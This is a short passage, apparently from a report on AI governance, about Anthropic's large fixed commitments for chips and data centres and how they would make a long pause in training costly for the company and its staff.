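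By the time of its listing, Anthropic also had large bills that it could not cancel. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the company's commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, some spread over ten years. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and many of its customers can leave at any time. If it paused training while competitors released better models, it would still owe the money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that employees on plain salaries would prefer safer, less profitable choices. With bills this large, even they might worry that they would lose their jobs in a long pause.
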